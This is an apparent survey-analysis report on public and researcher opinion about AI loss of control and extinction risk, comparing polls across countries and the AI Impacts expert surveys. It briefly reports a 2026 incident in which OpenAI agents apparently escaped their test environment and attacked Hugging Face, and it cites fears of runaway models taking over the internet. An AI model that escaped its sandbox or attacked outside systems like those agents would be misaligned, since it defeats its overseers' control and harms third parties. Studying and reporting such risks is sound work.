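Fear of extinction followed a different path from general unease about AI. In early 2023, Monmouth found that worry about human existence had grown by 11 points since 2015, while views of AI's effect on jobs and the quality of life had barely changed. Pew's figure held steady after 2023, but YouGov's dropped by ten points and then regained most of the loss. News coverage is one plausible reason. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development was making headlines in spring 2023 and had presumably faded from memory by late 2024. People encounter AI every week at work and in their children's homework, so their general unease depends less on the news.

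But the two kinds of worry have also risen together. In YouGov's polls, the share who think AI's effects on society will be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. Pew found no rise over roughly the same period.

Pew's question may be unable to detect a growth in worry. It measures which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is, so somebody who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified today gives the same answer both times. More specific worries have grown while Pew's overall figure did not change. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in polls by Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise over about the same time, from 73% to 79%.

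A steady total can also hide opposite changes in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew doesn't break down fear of losing control by age, and young adults may well be thinking of their careers, since 73% of them now expect AI to lead to job losses, up from 61% two years earlier.

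### Where opinion stood in 2025

Judging what 2026 changed requires a baseline from 2025, but the polls from that summer differ. YouGov's 43% is from the end of June, and the Reuters/Ipsos 67% is from August. In between, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found 69% of 1,509 adults at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans".

Verasight's wording is closer to loss of control than anything about extinction, since machines could dominate people without killing them. It is also easier to say yes to. The scale offered three degrees of concern and only one way of being unconcerned:

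- extremely concerned, 21%;
- very concerned, 20%;
- somewhat concerned, 28%;
- not at all concerned, 25%;
- unfamiliar with the topic, 5%.

People who were a little doubtful had no suitable answer except "somewhat". Counting only the top two answers gives 41%, still a lot for a scenario that most people would know from films.

Verasight's 69% can't be used as a baseline for Quinnipiac's 73% of September 2026, because the two questions describe different dangers and offer different answer choices.

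### The events of July and September 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). The agents had worked together during tests, escaped their restricted environment and attacked an outside site, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Politico*, 2026).

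In September, people inside the industry warned about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned between 5 and 11 September and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development and argued that, without safeguards, AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. According to Kommersant, he feared that a swarm of runaway models could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, Blaze Media reported. In the same weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race.

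There was reason to expect these events to change minds. In a conversation about its early June poll, The Argument suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, though one speaker, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would move it. The July break-in was a small example of such a danger becoming real. The September warnings were testimony, so their effect depends on whether people believe those who gave them.

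### Polls before and after

A fair test requires asking a question in the same words before and after 16 July. Judging by results published up to early October, nobody has done this with a national sample within a few months of the events.

| Question | Latest reading up to mid-July 2026 | First reading after that |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (June 2025) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) |
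| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | None |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 39% (16 June–19 July 2026) | None |
| Reuters/Ipsos: consequences beyond our control | 67% (August 2025) | None |
| Verasight: concerned about AI dominating humans | 69% (August 2025) | None |
| CBS News: worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | None | "Most" (September 2026) |
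| Quinnipiac University Poll: concerned that AI could threaten human survival | None | 73% (September 2026) |

CBS polled Americans about AI in both May and September. Its report on the May poll (CBS News, 2026) covers jobs, the motives of AI companies and government policy, but does not mention AI acting by itself, so it provides no earlier figure to compare with September's.

The Annenberg survey missed the events by days. It polled Americans in February and March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, it could compare each person's two answers, which removes most of the chance variation that comes from sampling different people. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. Measured within individuals, the change was a fall of 1.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. That range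 includes zero, so the survey detected no change. It did detect a rise of almost 12 points in opposition to new data centres nearby over the same period.

But the second wave closed three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Almost everyone had answered before the disclosure. Annenberg's result therefore shows that Americans were not turning against AI in general during the first half of 2026, at least not fast enough to measure, but it doesn't cover what happened next. A third wave with the same people would show whether their general outlook worsened after July. If it included a new question about losing control of AI, there would be no earlier answers to compare with.

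YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) makes the most direct claim of a recent rise. It reports a poll for The Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. "Risks" can mean lost jobs, deepfakes or rogue machines, so a rise on this measure wouldn't show that fear of losing control had grown.

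### Liberals and conservatives

The best evidence on the fear that AI will end humanity comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September 2026. The share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

If liberals are three in ten adults, their 19-point rise alone would add about six points to the national total. That would lift it from 43–46% in 2023 to roughly half of all adults, the highest figure in YouGov's series. But this estimate relies on a guess that moderates' views didn't change, and they could have moved either way.

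Reuters/Ipsos polling also suggests that conservatives were more worried at first. In its May 2023 poll, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a danger to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to Business Insider. In Politico's September 2026 poll, Harris voters were more worried, by about ten points. The two polls asked different questions, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared, but YouGov found the same reversal.

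Part of the change among liberals seems to predate the break-in and the warnings. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race in early 2026, Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%. Democrats have also become more worried about problems unrelated to an escaped agent. About two-thirds of them are now highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll cited in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Some liberals may be telling pollsters they fear extinction because they have turned against AI in general, or against the president who champions it.

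The partisan divide is recent. In the spring, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg survey, said in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) that concern about AI was bipartisan. Even in June and July, Democrats were only five points more negative than Republicans on Annenberg's question about AI's impact on the country.

Conservatives heard about the same break-in and the same warnings, but their concern about extinction was the same as in 2023. Either the events frightened few people who weren't already becoming more negative about AI, or conservative concern had fallen since 2023, as the national figure did in 2024, and the events brought it back up. A YouGov reading from June 2026, split by ideology, would help distinguish these explanations, because the second implies that conservative concern was below 44% then.

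## How worried are people in other countries?

In November 2026, 59% of Russians said that fears of AI getting out of human control are justified. Three in four Britons are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, about the same share as in the United States. One in four Australians see a risk of human extinction within 20 years. These figures don't show which country is most worried, because the pollsters asked different questions. Even within Britain, one poll found that 75% see AI as a threat to humanity, while another found 19%.

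### A direct question in Russia

The polling agency Russian Field and the popular-science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that the further development of AI may get out of human control are justified or exaggerated. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda gives the full set of answers:

- definitely justified, 18%;
- rather justified, 41%;
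- rather exaggerated, 24%;
- definitely exaggerated, 7%;
- hard to say, 10%.

The newspaper reports a total of more than 60% for "justified", but its own figures add up to 59%. Lenta.ru's *В России испугались потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) puts it at 60%. Weighting each age group's answer by the group's share of the sample gives 59.75%, so the true total is probably just under 60%.

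Few polls in any country ask about loss of control this directly. The question doesn't mention extinction, it presents both views equally (which guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given), and it lets people say they are unsure. But it asks whether the fear is justified, not whether respondents feel it. Lenta.ru's headline, roughly "Russia has taken fright at losing control of AI", claims more than the answers show. The Russian wording is also ambiguous because it literally refers to the development of AI getting out of control. A respondent who thinks governments can't restrain AI companies could answer "justified" as readily as one who expects machines to disobey.

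Respondents to Naked Science's *Готовность россиян к технологиям будущего* (2026) were less concentrated in big cities than online samples often are. 41% lived in small towns and villages, and 13% in Moscow or St Petersburg. The stated margin of error, 2.31 points, does not account for weighting.

Other questions produce much lower figures in Russia. In July 2025, www1.ru's *I'll be back* (2025) reported that nearly a third of Russians feared a "rise of the machines". The same site's *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State* (2025) says that 38% distrust AI, and that 26% of those cited AI getting out of human control as a reason. That is about 10% of all respondents, close to the share of Americans who mentioned control when Pew asked why they saw AI as risky.

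The Institute of Modern Media and the television channel Nauka measure salience by asking Russians every year to name scientific advances that alarm them, without suggesting answers. In December 2025, 27% of 1,600 people named something to do with AI, up 12 points in a year, according to Rambler's *Тревожность вокруг искусственного интеллекта выросла почти вдвое*. Weapons came second with 4%, and 49% said no scientific advance alarmed them. The researchers put "enslavement of people by robots" and the loss of jobs in the same category, so the share who had loss of control in mind must be below 27%, perhaps far below.

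AI first topped that list in 2023, when the institute switched from telephone interviews to online forms, so some of the change since 2022 may come from the switch. The switch can't explain the 12-point rise in 2025, because both of the surveys being compared were online.

### Britain and Australia

In December 2025, YouGov asked British adults how concerned they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. It found that 29% were very concerned, 45% were somewhat concerned, and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. YouGov's published total for the very and somewhat concerned is 75% rather than 74%, presumably because of rounding.

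Quinnipiac's American question about human survival is similar enough for a rough comparison, and its total was 73%. Among Americans, 38% were very concerned, compared with 29% in YouGov's poll. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce, but nationality is only one possible reason for it. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside the industry, while YouGov used an online panel seven months before the break-in.

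The research firm Censuswide found much less worry when it surveyed 2,000 British adults in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports that only 19% considered AI a "threat to humanity". The difference probably comes from how the question was asked, since a year of alarming news is unlikely to have calmed most of the people who were worried. Censuswide seems to have given people a list of worries and let them tick the ones they shared, as 14% were concerned about AI getting them into legal trouble and 9% had no worries at all. People who tick boxes tend to pick what bothers them most and skip the rest, whereas YouGov's respondents had to answer a question about this one danger.

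TechRadar also reports that 84% of Britons fear handing too much control to AI agents. That figure includes everyone who would give AI "moderate" access to their lives, and calling all of them afraid is an exaggeration.

Large majorities in Britain and Russia want people to keep the final say. YouGov found that 72% of Britons would never trust AI to act for them without approval of each action. In Russia, 80% think AI should help people with important decisions but not make them, according to Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei's *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку*. The bank Sber, which develops AI, ran that poll with the media company Rambler&Co. In August 2021, 85% of 2,007 Russians told researchers at HSE University that people should make the final decisions in matters such as public services and school grades. These polls measured how people want AI to be used, not how many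 expect to lose control of it.

British surveys mostly cover passive loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, on a small scale. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), nine in ten British adults thought AI was beneficial for detecting cancer, but 56% were concerned about relying on it too heavily in place of professional judgement. People can also mention fear of a runaway system as an afterthought. In open-ended YouGov interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, a man from the South East of England described how criminals could clone a child's voice, then added that he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control".

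More general British questions are even less informative about worry over control. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 38% of adults thought AI brings more risks than benefits, while 13% thought the reverse. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten are worried about AI's economic impact. That is almost as many as YouGov's 75%, but people can fear unemployment caused by AI that remains under human control.

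Survey results in Australia show a similar spread. *KPMG, PwC surveys find Australians are cautious about AI* (Partis, 2025) reported in October 2025 that 64% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm KPMG feared a loss of "personal or societal control" because of AI. That phrase could cover an algorithm that rejects a loan application as well as a machine takeover. In the same month, the pollster Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 Australians by text message, and 25% believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. The rise is too large to be chance if the earlier sample had at least 1,000 people. Unlike the American questions about extinction, this one specifies a time frame.

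The University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence comes closer to measuring worry about misalignment. In its first round, in early 2024, researchers showed 1,141 Australians 14 possible bad outcomes. Respondents were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. That item covers several kinds of failure, including a chatbot giving bad medical advice. About a third of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Roy Morgan found a smaller share in both years, as one would expect, because its question covered only 20 years.

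*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports how much risk the 933 Australians in the 2025 round would tolerate. About half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The researchers supplied the 5% in the question, so the answers don't show how high Australians think the risk is. "Catastrophe" also includes misuse, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

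### China, India, Africa and Latin America

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) points out that much of the research on attitudes to AI has been done in Western, English-speaking countries. The study surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States, using the same questions everywhere, which removes the largest obstacle to comparing countries. But it classified general feelings about AI into the four named in its title, and "worrying" could refer to anything from surveillance to robots. Across the eight countries, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, according to the literature review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The answers also date from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what Indians, Nigerians or Brazilians think today.

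Pew has asked its concerned-or-excited question in other countries, and the Ipsos AI Monitor asks whether products and services that use AI make people nervous. Answers to both can be used to compare unease across countries, but neither question isolates fear of losing control.

China is the usual example of a country at ease with AI. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, 72% of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States (cited in HSE University, *ANR-Lab researcher Anna Kartasheva made a comment on RBC (РБК)*). People who trust today's chatbots may still fear what later systems might do.

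*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) offers a hint that some Chinese people see such a risk, though neither its Chinese nor its German sample supports a claim about a whole country. Participants rated how risky they found statements about AI, on a scale with 100% as the maximum and negative scores for low risk. The Chinese participants gave 40% to AI surpassing human intelligence and 100% to criminals misusing AI. A score of 100% means that everyone who rated the statement chose the top of the scale, which is very unlikely unless very few people rated it. The German participants gave one of their highest risk scores, 83.3%, to AI increasing social justice. It is hard to see why they would find this risky, and some may have misread the task.

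| Country and source | When and whom | Question | Answer | Is it about loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Komsomolskaya Pravda | November 2026, 1,800 adults, online | Are fears that AI's development may get out of human control justified? | Justified: 59% | Yes, though "development" is ambiguous |
| Russia, Rambler | December 2025, 1,600 adults, online | Which scientific advances alarm you? | Something to do with AI: 27% | Partly, mixed with jobs |
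| Britain, YouGov | December 2025, about 1,200 adults, online | How concerned are you that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | Very or somewhat: 75% | No, any cause counts |
| Britain, TechRadar | Autumn 2026, 2,000 adults | Worries about AI, probably from a list | "Threat to humanity": 19% | No, any cause counts |
| Britain, ONS | June 2026, adults | Does AI bring more risks or more benefits? | More risks: 38% | No, general |
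| Australia, Partis | 2025 | Fear of losing personal or societal control because of AI | 64% | Yes, but everyday losses count too |
| Australia, Roy Morgan | October 2025, 3,543 adults, text message | Does AI present a risk of human extinction within 20 years? | Yes: 25% | No, only the worst outcome |
| Eight countries, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* | Published 2020, 10,005 people | General feelings about AI | Varies by country | No, general |

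### Older Russians worry more, and so may older people elsewhere

In the Russian survey, belief that the fear is justified rises with every age group:

| Age | Fear of losing control is justified |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% |
| 30–44 | 55% |
| 45–59 | 62% |
| 60 and over | 68% |

The youngest group made up 15% of the sample, or about 270 people, and the oldest 30%, or about 540. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about seven points for the difference between them, so sampling error does not explain the 19-point gap. It could explain the four-point gap between women (61%) and men (57%).

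An earlier survey in Russia showed the same pattern. In April 2023, the Public Opinion Foundation found that 33% of adults, and 40% of those over 60, saw negative consequences for humanity in the rapid spread of neural networks, according to Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023). Those who did named mental decline, unemployment, growing dependence on AI and dangerous technical failures, so older people seem to be gloomier about AI in general.

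Older people in Australia and Britain tend to view AI less favourably on general questions. Australians aged 65 and over are the most likely to say that AI creates more problems than it solves (68%), and those aged 35 to 49 are the least likely (62%). In Britain, 47% of people aged 16 to 29 expect AI to benefit them, compared with 36% of all adults.

Young Americans, by contrast, are more uneasy than older Americans on two general measures, Pew's concerned-or-excited question and AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI development. This doesn't establish that the age pattern in fear of losing control differs between the two countries, because only the Russian figures are about control. Young Russians might also express more worry than their elders if asked Pew's and AP-NORC's questions.

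One British poll does resemble the American pattern. In September 2026, the pollster Opinium found that almost one in four adults had stopped using AI or used it less because of warnings about its dangers, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. But young people may have cut back more because they used AI more to begin with. In YouGov's December survey, 58% of those aged 18 to 24 used it frequently, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over, and 37% of all adults hadn't used it at all in the past year.

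### Why the figures differ between countries

Question wording and format are by far the best-supported explanation for the differences between surveys. Two British figures from different questions are 56 points apart, two Australian ones 39 and two Russian ones 32, while roughly matching questions in Britain and the United States produced totals two points apart. A 30-point gap between two countries that used different questions may therefore have nothing to do with the countries.

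People often say that trust in government makes some nations calmer about AI. The Edelman figures for China and the United States fit that idea, but they measure trust in AI, not government, and trusting AI is nearly the same as not worrying about it. Australians are both distrustful and worried. Only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% think the government is more likely to regulate too little than too much. But data from one country can't show whether distrust causes the worry, and these figures mostly concern companies and regulation.

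The evidence on income is indirect and comes from one country. HSE University found that Russians with high incomes, like young Russians, were more inclined than others to let technology make decisions. But in the 2026 survey, Russians with a degree, who usually have higher incomes, were more likely to consider the fear justified (62%, compared with 57% of those without one). That five-point difference is close to the most that chance could produce, so neither result is a good reason to expect rich countries to worry more or less than poor ones.

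Young Britons use and trust AI more than older Britons do, perhaps because familiarity reassures them. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and young Americans have grown warier of AI while using it.

Online samples with too many city dwellers probably distort results less than critics fear, at least in Australia. Roy Morgan found that 63% of urban Australians and 69% of those in regional areas think AI creates more problems than it solves. If a sample were 90% urban when the country is 70% urban, the national figure would be only 1.2 points too low. The error could be much larger in India or Nigeria, where an online survey misses many people, and villagers without internet access may not think like those who have it.

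Translation and answering style could plausibly contribute to the differences between countries, but none of these surveys tests for either. "Concerned" may sound stronger or weaker in another language, and people in some countries may choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. Pollsters could check the translation by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to one language or the other. To check answering style, they could ask everyone to rate the same short description of a worried person and compare the ratings across countries.

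## What do AI researchers say?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or equally severe and permanent disempowerment, at 10%. The mean was 18%. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in, and published them in September 2026. The question covered every way AI could cause such a disaster. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers specifically about people being unable to control AI, and those researchers gave higher probabilities than colleagues asked about AI disasters of any kind. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way such a disaster could happen.

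### Four rounds of the same survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this type in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, so the overall figure depended heavily on the mix of groups.

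AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, invites researchers who published at particular leading academic venues in a given year to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Many respondents are early in their careers. In 2023, the typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

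For the 2023 survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. Before the main mailing, the team offered $50, or a donation of the same value, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team made everyone the same offer.

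Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published on its blog in October 2025, the team assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey to about 15 minutes and lets the team test several wordings on comparable groups. Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered one of the extinction questions because the others received a different version. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

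| Round | Who was invited | Respondents | Response rate | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | Not asked |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at two conferences | 738 | About 17% | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

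The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2016, researchers were asked only a broader question about extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)", and their median answer was 5%.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the 2024 round. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It again used three wordings of the extinction question, which 1,489 people answered in total. Their mean estimate was 18.2%, with 51% giving a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

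Most of the median's doubling from 5% to 10% comes from the way people choose numbers rather than from a sharp rise in worry. Respondents favour round figures, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. In 2024 the combined answers had only just passed that point. If about 15 of the 1,489 people had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

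The mean, which rose by 2.1 points, is a better guide to the size of the change. If half the 2024 respondents received the general wording, as in 2023, and their answers varied as much as they did then, the margin of error for that increase is also about 2.1 points. Researchers probably became a little more worried between late 2023 and late 2024, but the survey is far from showing that their worry doubled.

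Portfolio doesn't give a separate 2024 result for the wording about control. The general wording and all three wordings combined had almost the same mean, so the other two together must also have averaged about 18%. One of them could have been well above that and the other well below it, as happened in 2023. The 2023 figures are out of date as a measure of opinion, but they are still the best evidence of how naming loss of control in a question affects the answers.

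### Higher answers for a narrower question

In 2023, the team randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added a 100-year limit.

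| Wording | 2023: respondents | 2023: median | 2023: mean | 2022: respondents | 2022: median | 2022: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | | | |

If people's inability to control AI leads to extinction, then AI advances have led to extinction. The reverse doesn't hold, because people could also cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. In symbols:

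P(any AI-caused catastrophe) = P(catastrophe from inability to control) + P(catastrophe from other AI-related causes)

The probability of the outcome through loss of control can't exceed its total probability from all causes. Yet researchers gave loss of control 19.4% on average, compared with 16.2% for the total. Taken literally, these figures would leave misuse and every other cause with a probability of minus 3.2%, which is impossible.

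The researchers who answered the two questions were different people, so perhaps the control group just happened to be gloomier. The spread of the answers allows a check. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 26 points for the control wording and 23 for the general one:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 2.3 points

A gap of 3.2 points would occur by chance in less than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was in the same direction and larger, at 4.8 points, but with about 150 people in each group it could have been due to chance.

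The most likely explanation for the higher answers is that the question names a cause. People asked about "future AI advances" have to think of their own route to disaster, and some will give a low number because they can't think of one. The question about losing control gives them one. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman saw the same effect in professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Its estimate was higher than a second group's estimate of the chance that the two countries would break off relations for any reason.

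Some researchers may also have misread the control question as "If people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it that this causes extinction?" That is a conditional probability, which can reasonably be much higher than the chance of both things happening. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance that losing control would end humanity, should answer 10%. If they take the loss of control as given, they will answer 50%. Nobody knows how many respondents did this.

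The medians differ by a factor of two while the means differ by only a fifth because answers cluster on round numbers. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. The 51.4% must belong to the control wording, the only one with a median of 10%. A modest difference was enough to raise that share above half. Clustering can't explain why the control mean is higher.

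The 100-year version doesn't have this contradiction. A catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time, and the mean answer was 1.8 points lower than for the general version, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The 100-year answers also don't conflict with those for the control wording, which has no time limit.

But the answers conflict with another part of the survey. Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run, assuming it will exist. They define this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave the extremely bad one 9% on average. Most people would call human extinction extremely bad, so this figure should be at least as high as the 14 to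 19% for extinction or severe disempowerment.

The format probably accounts for some of this, because people who have to divide 100% among five options give the last one less than they would if asked about it alone. In a discussion of the results on the forum LessWrong, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a reader suggested that such answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. The reader later realised they had misread which questions were being compared, but the idea fits this pair. A researcher who would happily leave the future to wiser machines could count that as disempowerment without calling it bad.

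These results can't show how much of the danger comes from loss of control, in researchers' view. To measure this, AI Impacts would have to ask each respondent for their total estimate and then for the part due to loss of control. The surveys also don't measure how likely researchers think it is that people will lose control but survive and regain their power. Someone could expect several damaging but temporary losses of control this century, put extinction at 1%, and be counted among the least worried respondents.

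### What researchers expect of future AI systems

Other questions in the 2023 round dealt more directly with the conditions under which people might lose control of AI. About 650 researchers rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of these researchers, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would frequently surprise humans with their behaviour. Respondents rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

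That is somewhat reassuring, because the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on systems that seek power. A system can surprise people and still be easy to switch off. But the question was whether any leading system would seek power, and many researchers didn't rule it out.

Only 20% of 912 AI researchers gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. People could still control a system they don't understand by restricting what it can access, but they would have more trouble noticing that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

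Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a short version of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about misalignment, the problem that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. More than half called it a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought the danger was far off, or that nobody could do much about it yet.

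When researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, the scenarios they rated most concerning involved people using AI against other people. Of 1,345 respondents, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Like the public's worry scales, these ratings mix likelihood with severity, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

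Of the researchers surveyed, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. This doesn't necessarily contradict their own estimates of the risk, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still think that most frightened people are worried about the wrong thing.

Respondents were split on the pace of AI development. When asked what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This may have been much more popular because it doesn't require slowing AI development.

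### Who didn't answer

The most common criticism of these surveys is about the people who ignored the invitation. A reader commenting under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many researchers aren't very worried about AI, may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

Grace replies in the FAQ that most invited researchers couldn't have known the survey would ask about risks. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention them. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject drove unworried researchers away, more of them should have left when they came to it.

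She also says that a 15% response rate is typical for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis that she cites found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but predicted about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. AI Impacts therefore did no worse than others, but the views of the people who didn't reply may still differ from those of the people who did.

How different would the silent researchers have to be? Take the question about extremely bad outcomes, where 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. The median for all the researchers contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than half of them held that view. Let x be the percentage among those who didn't reply:

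0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × x = 50, so x ≈ 48.6

The median for all the researchers surveyed would fall below 5% if 48% of those who didn't reply put the chance at 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who did. A ten-point gap is plausible, so the exact median is not very reliable. The broader finding that a substantial share of researchers put the chance at 5% or more is more reliable. For only one in five of all the researchers to hold that view, the share among those who didn't reply would have to be about 13%, far below the 58% among those who did.

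Grace defends the 2023 round, but the critics have a better case against the 2024 one. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so the views of people who didn't reply matter even more. AI Impacts also discarded 23% of the replies. In the FAQ, Grace lists an exclusion of about 20% among the faults of a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025). It is reasonable to discard replies from people invited by mistake, but so many mistaken invitations suggest that the address list was poor.

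In 2023, women were about two-thirds as likely to take part in the survey as invited researchers in general, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part. Those who did reply gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans, so the overall figures would probably have been higher if more of them had replied.

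### Interest in the subject, and lack of it

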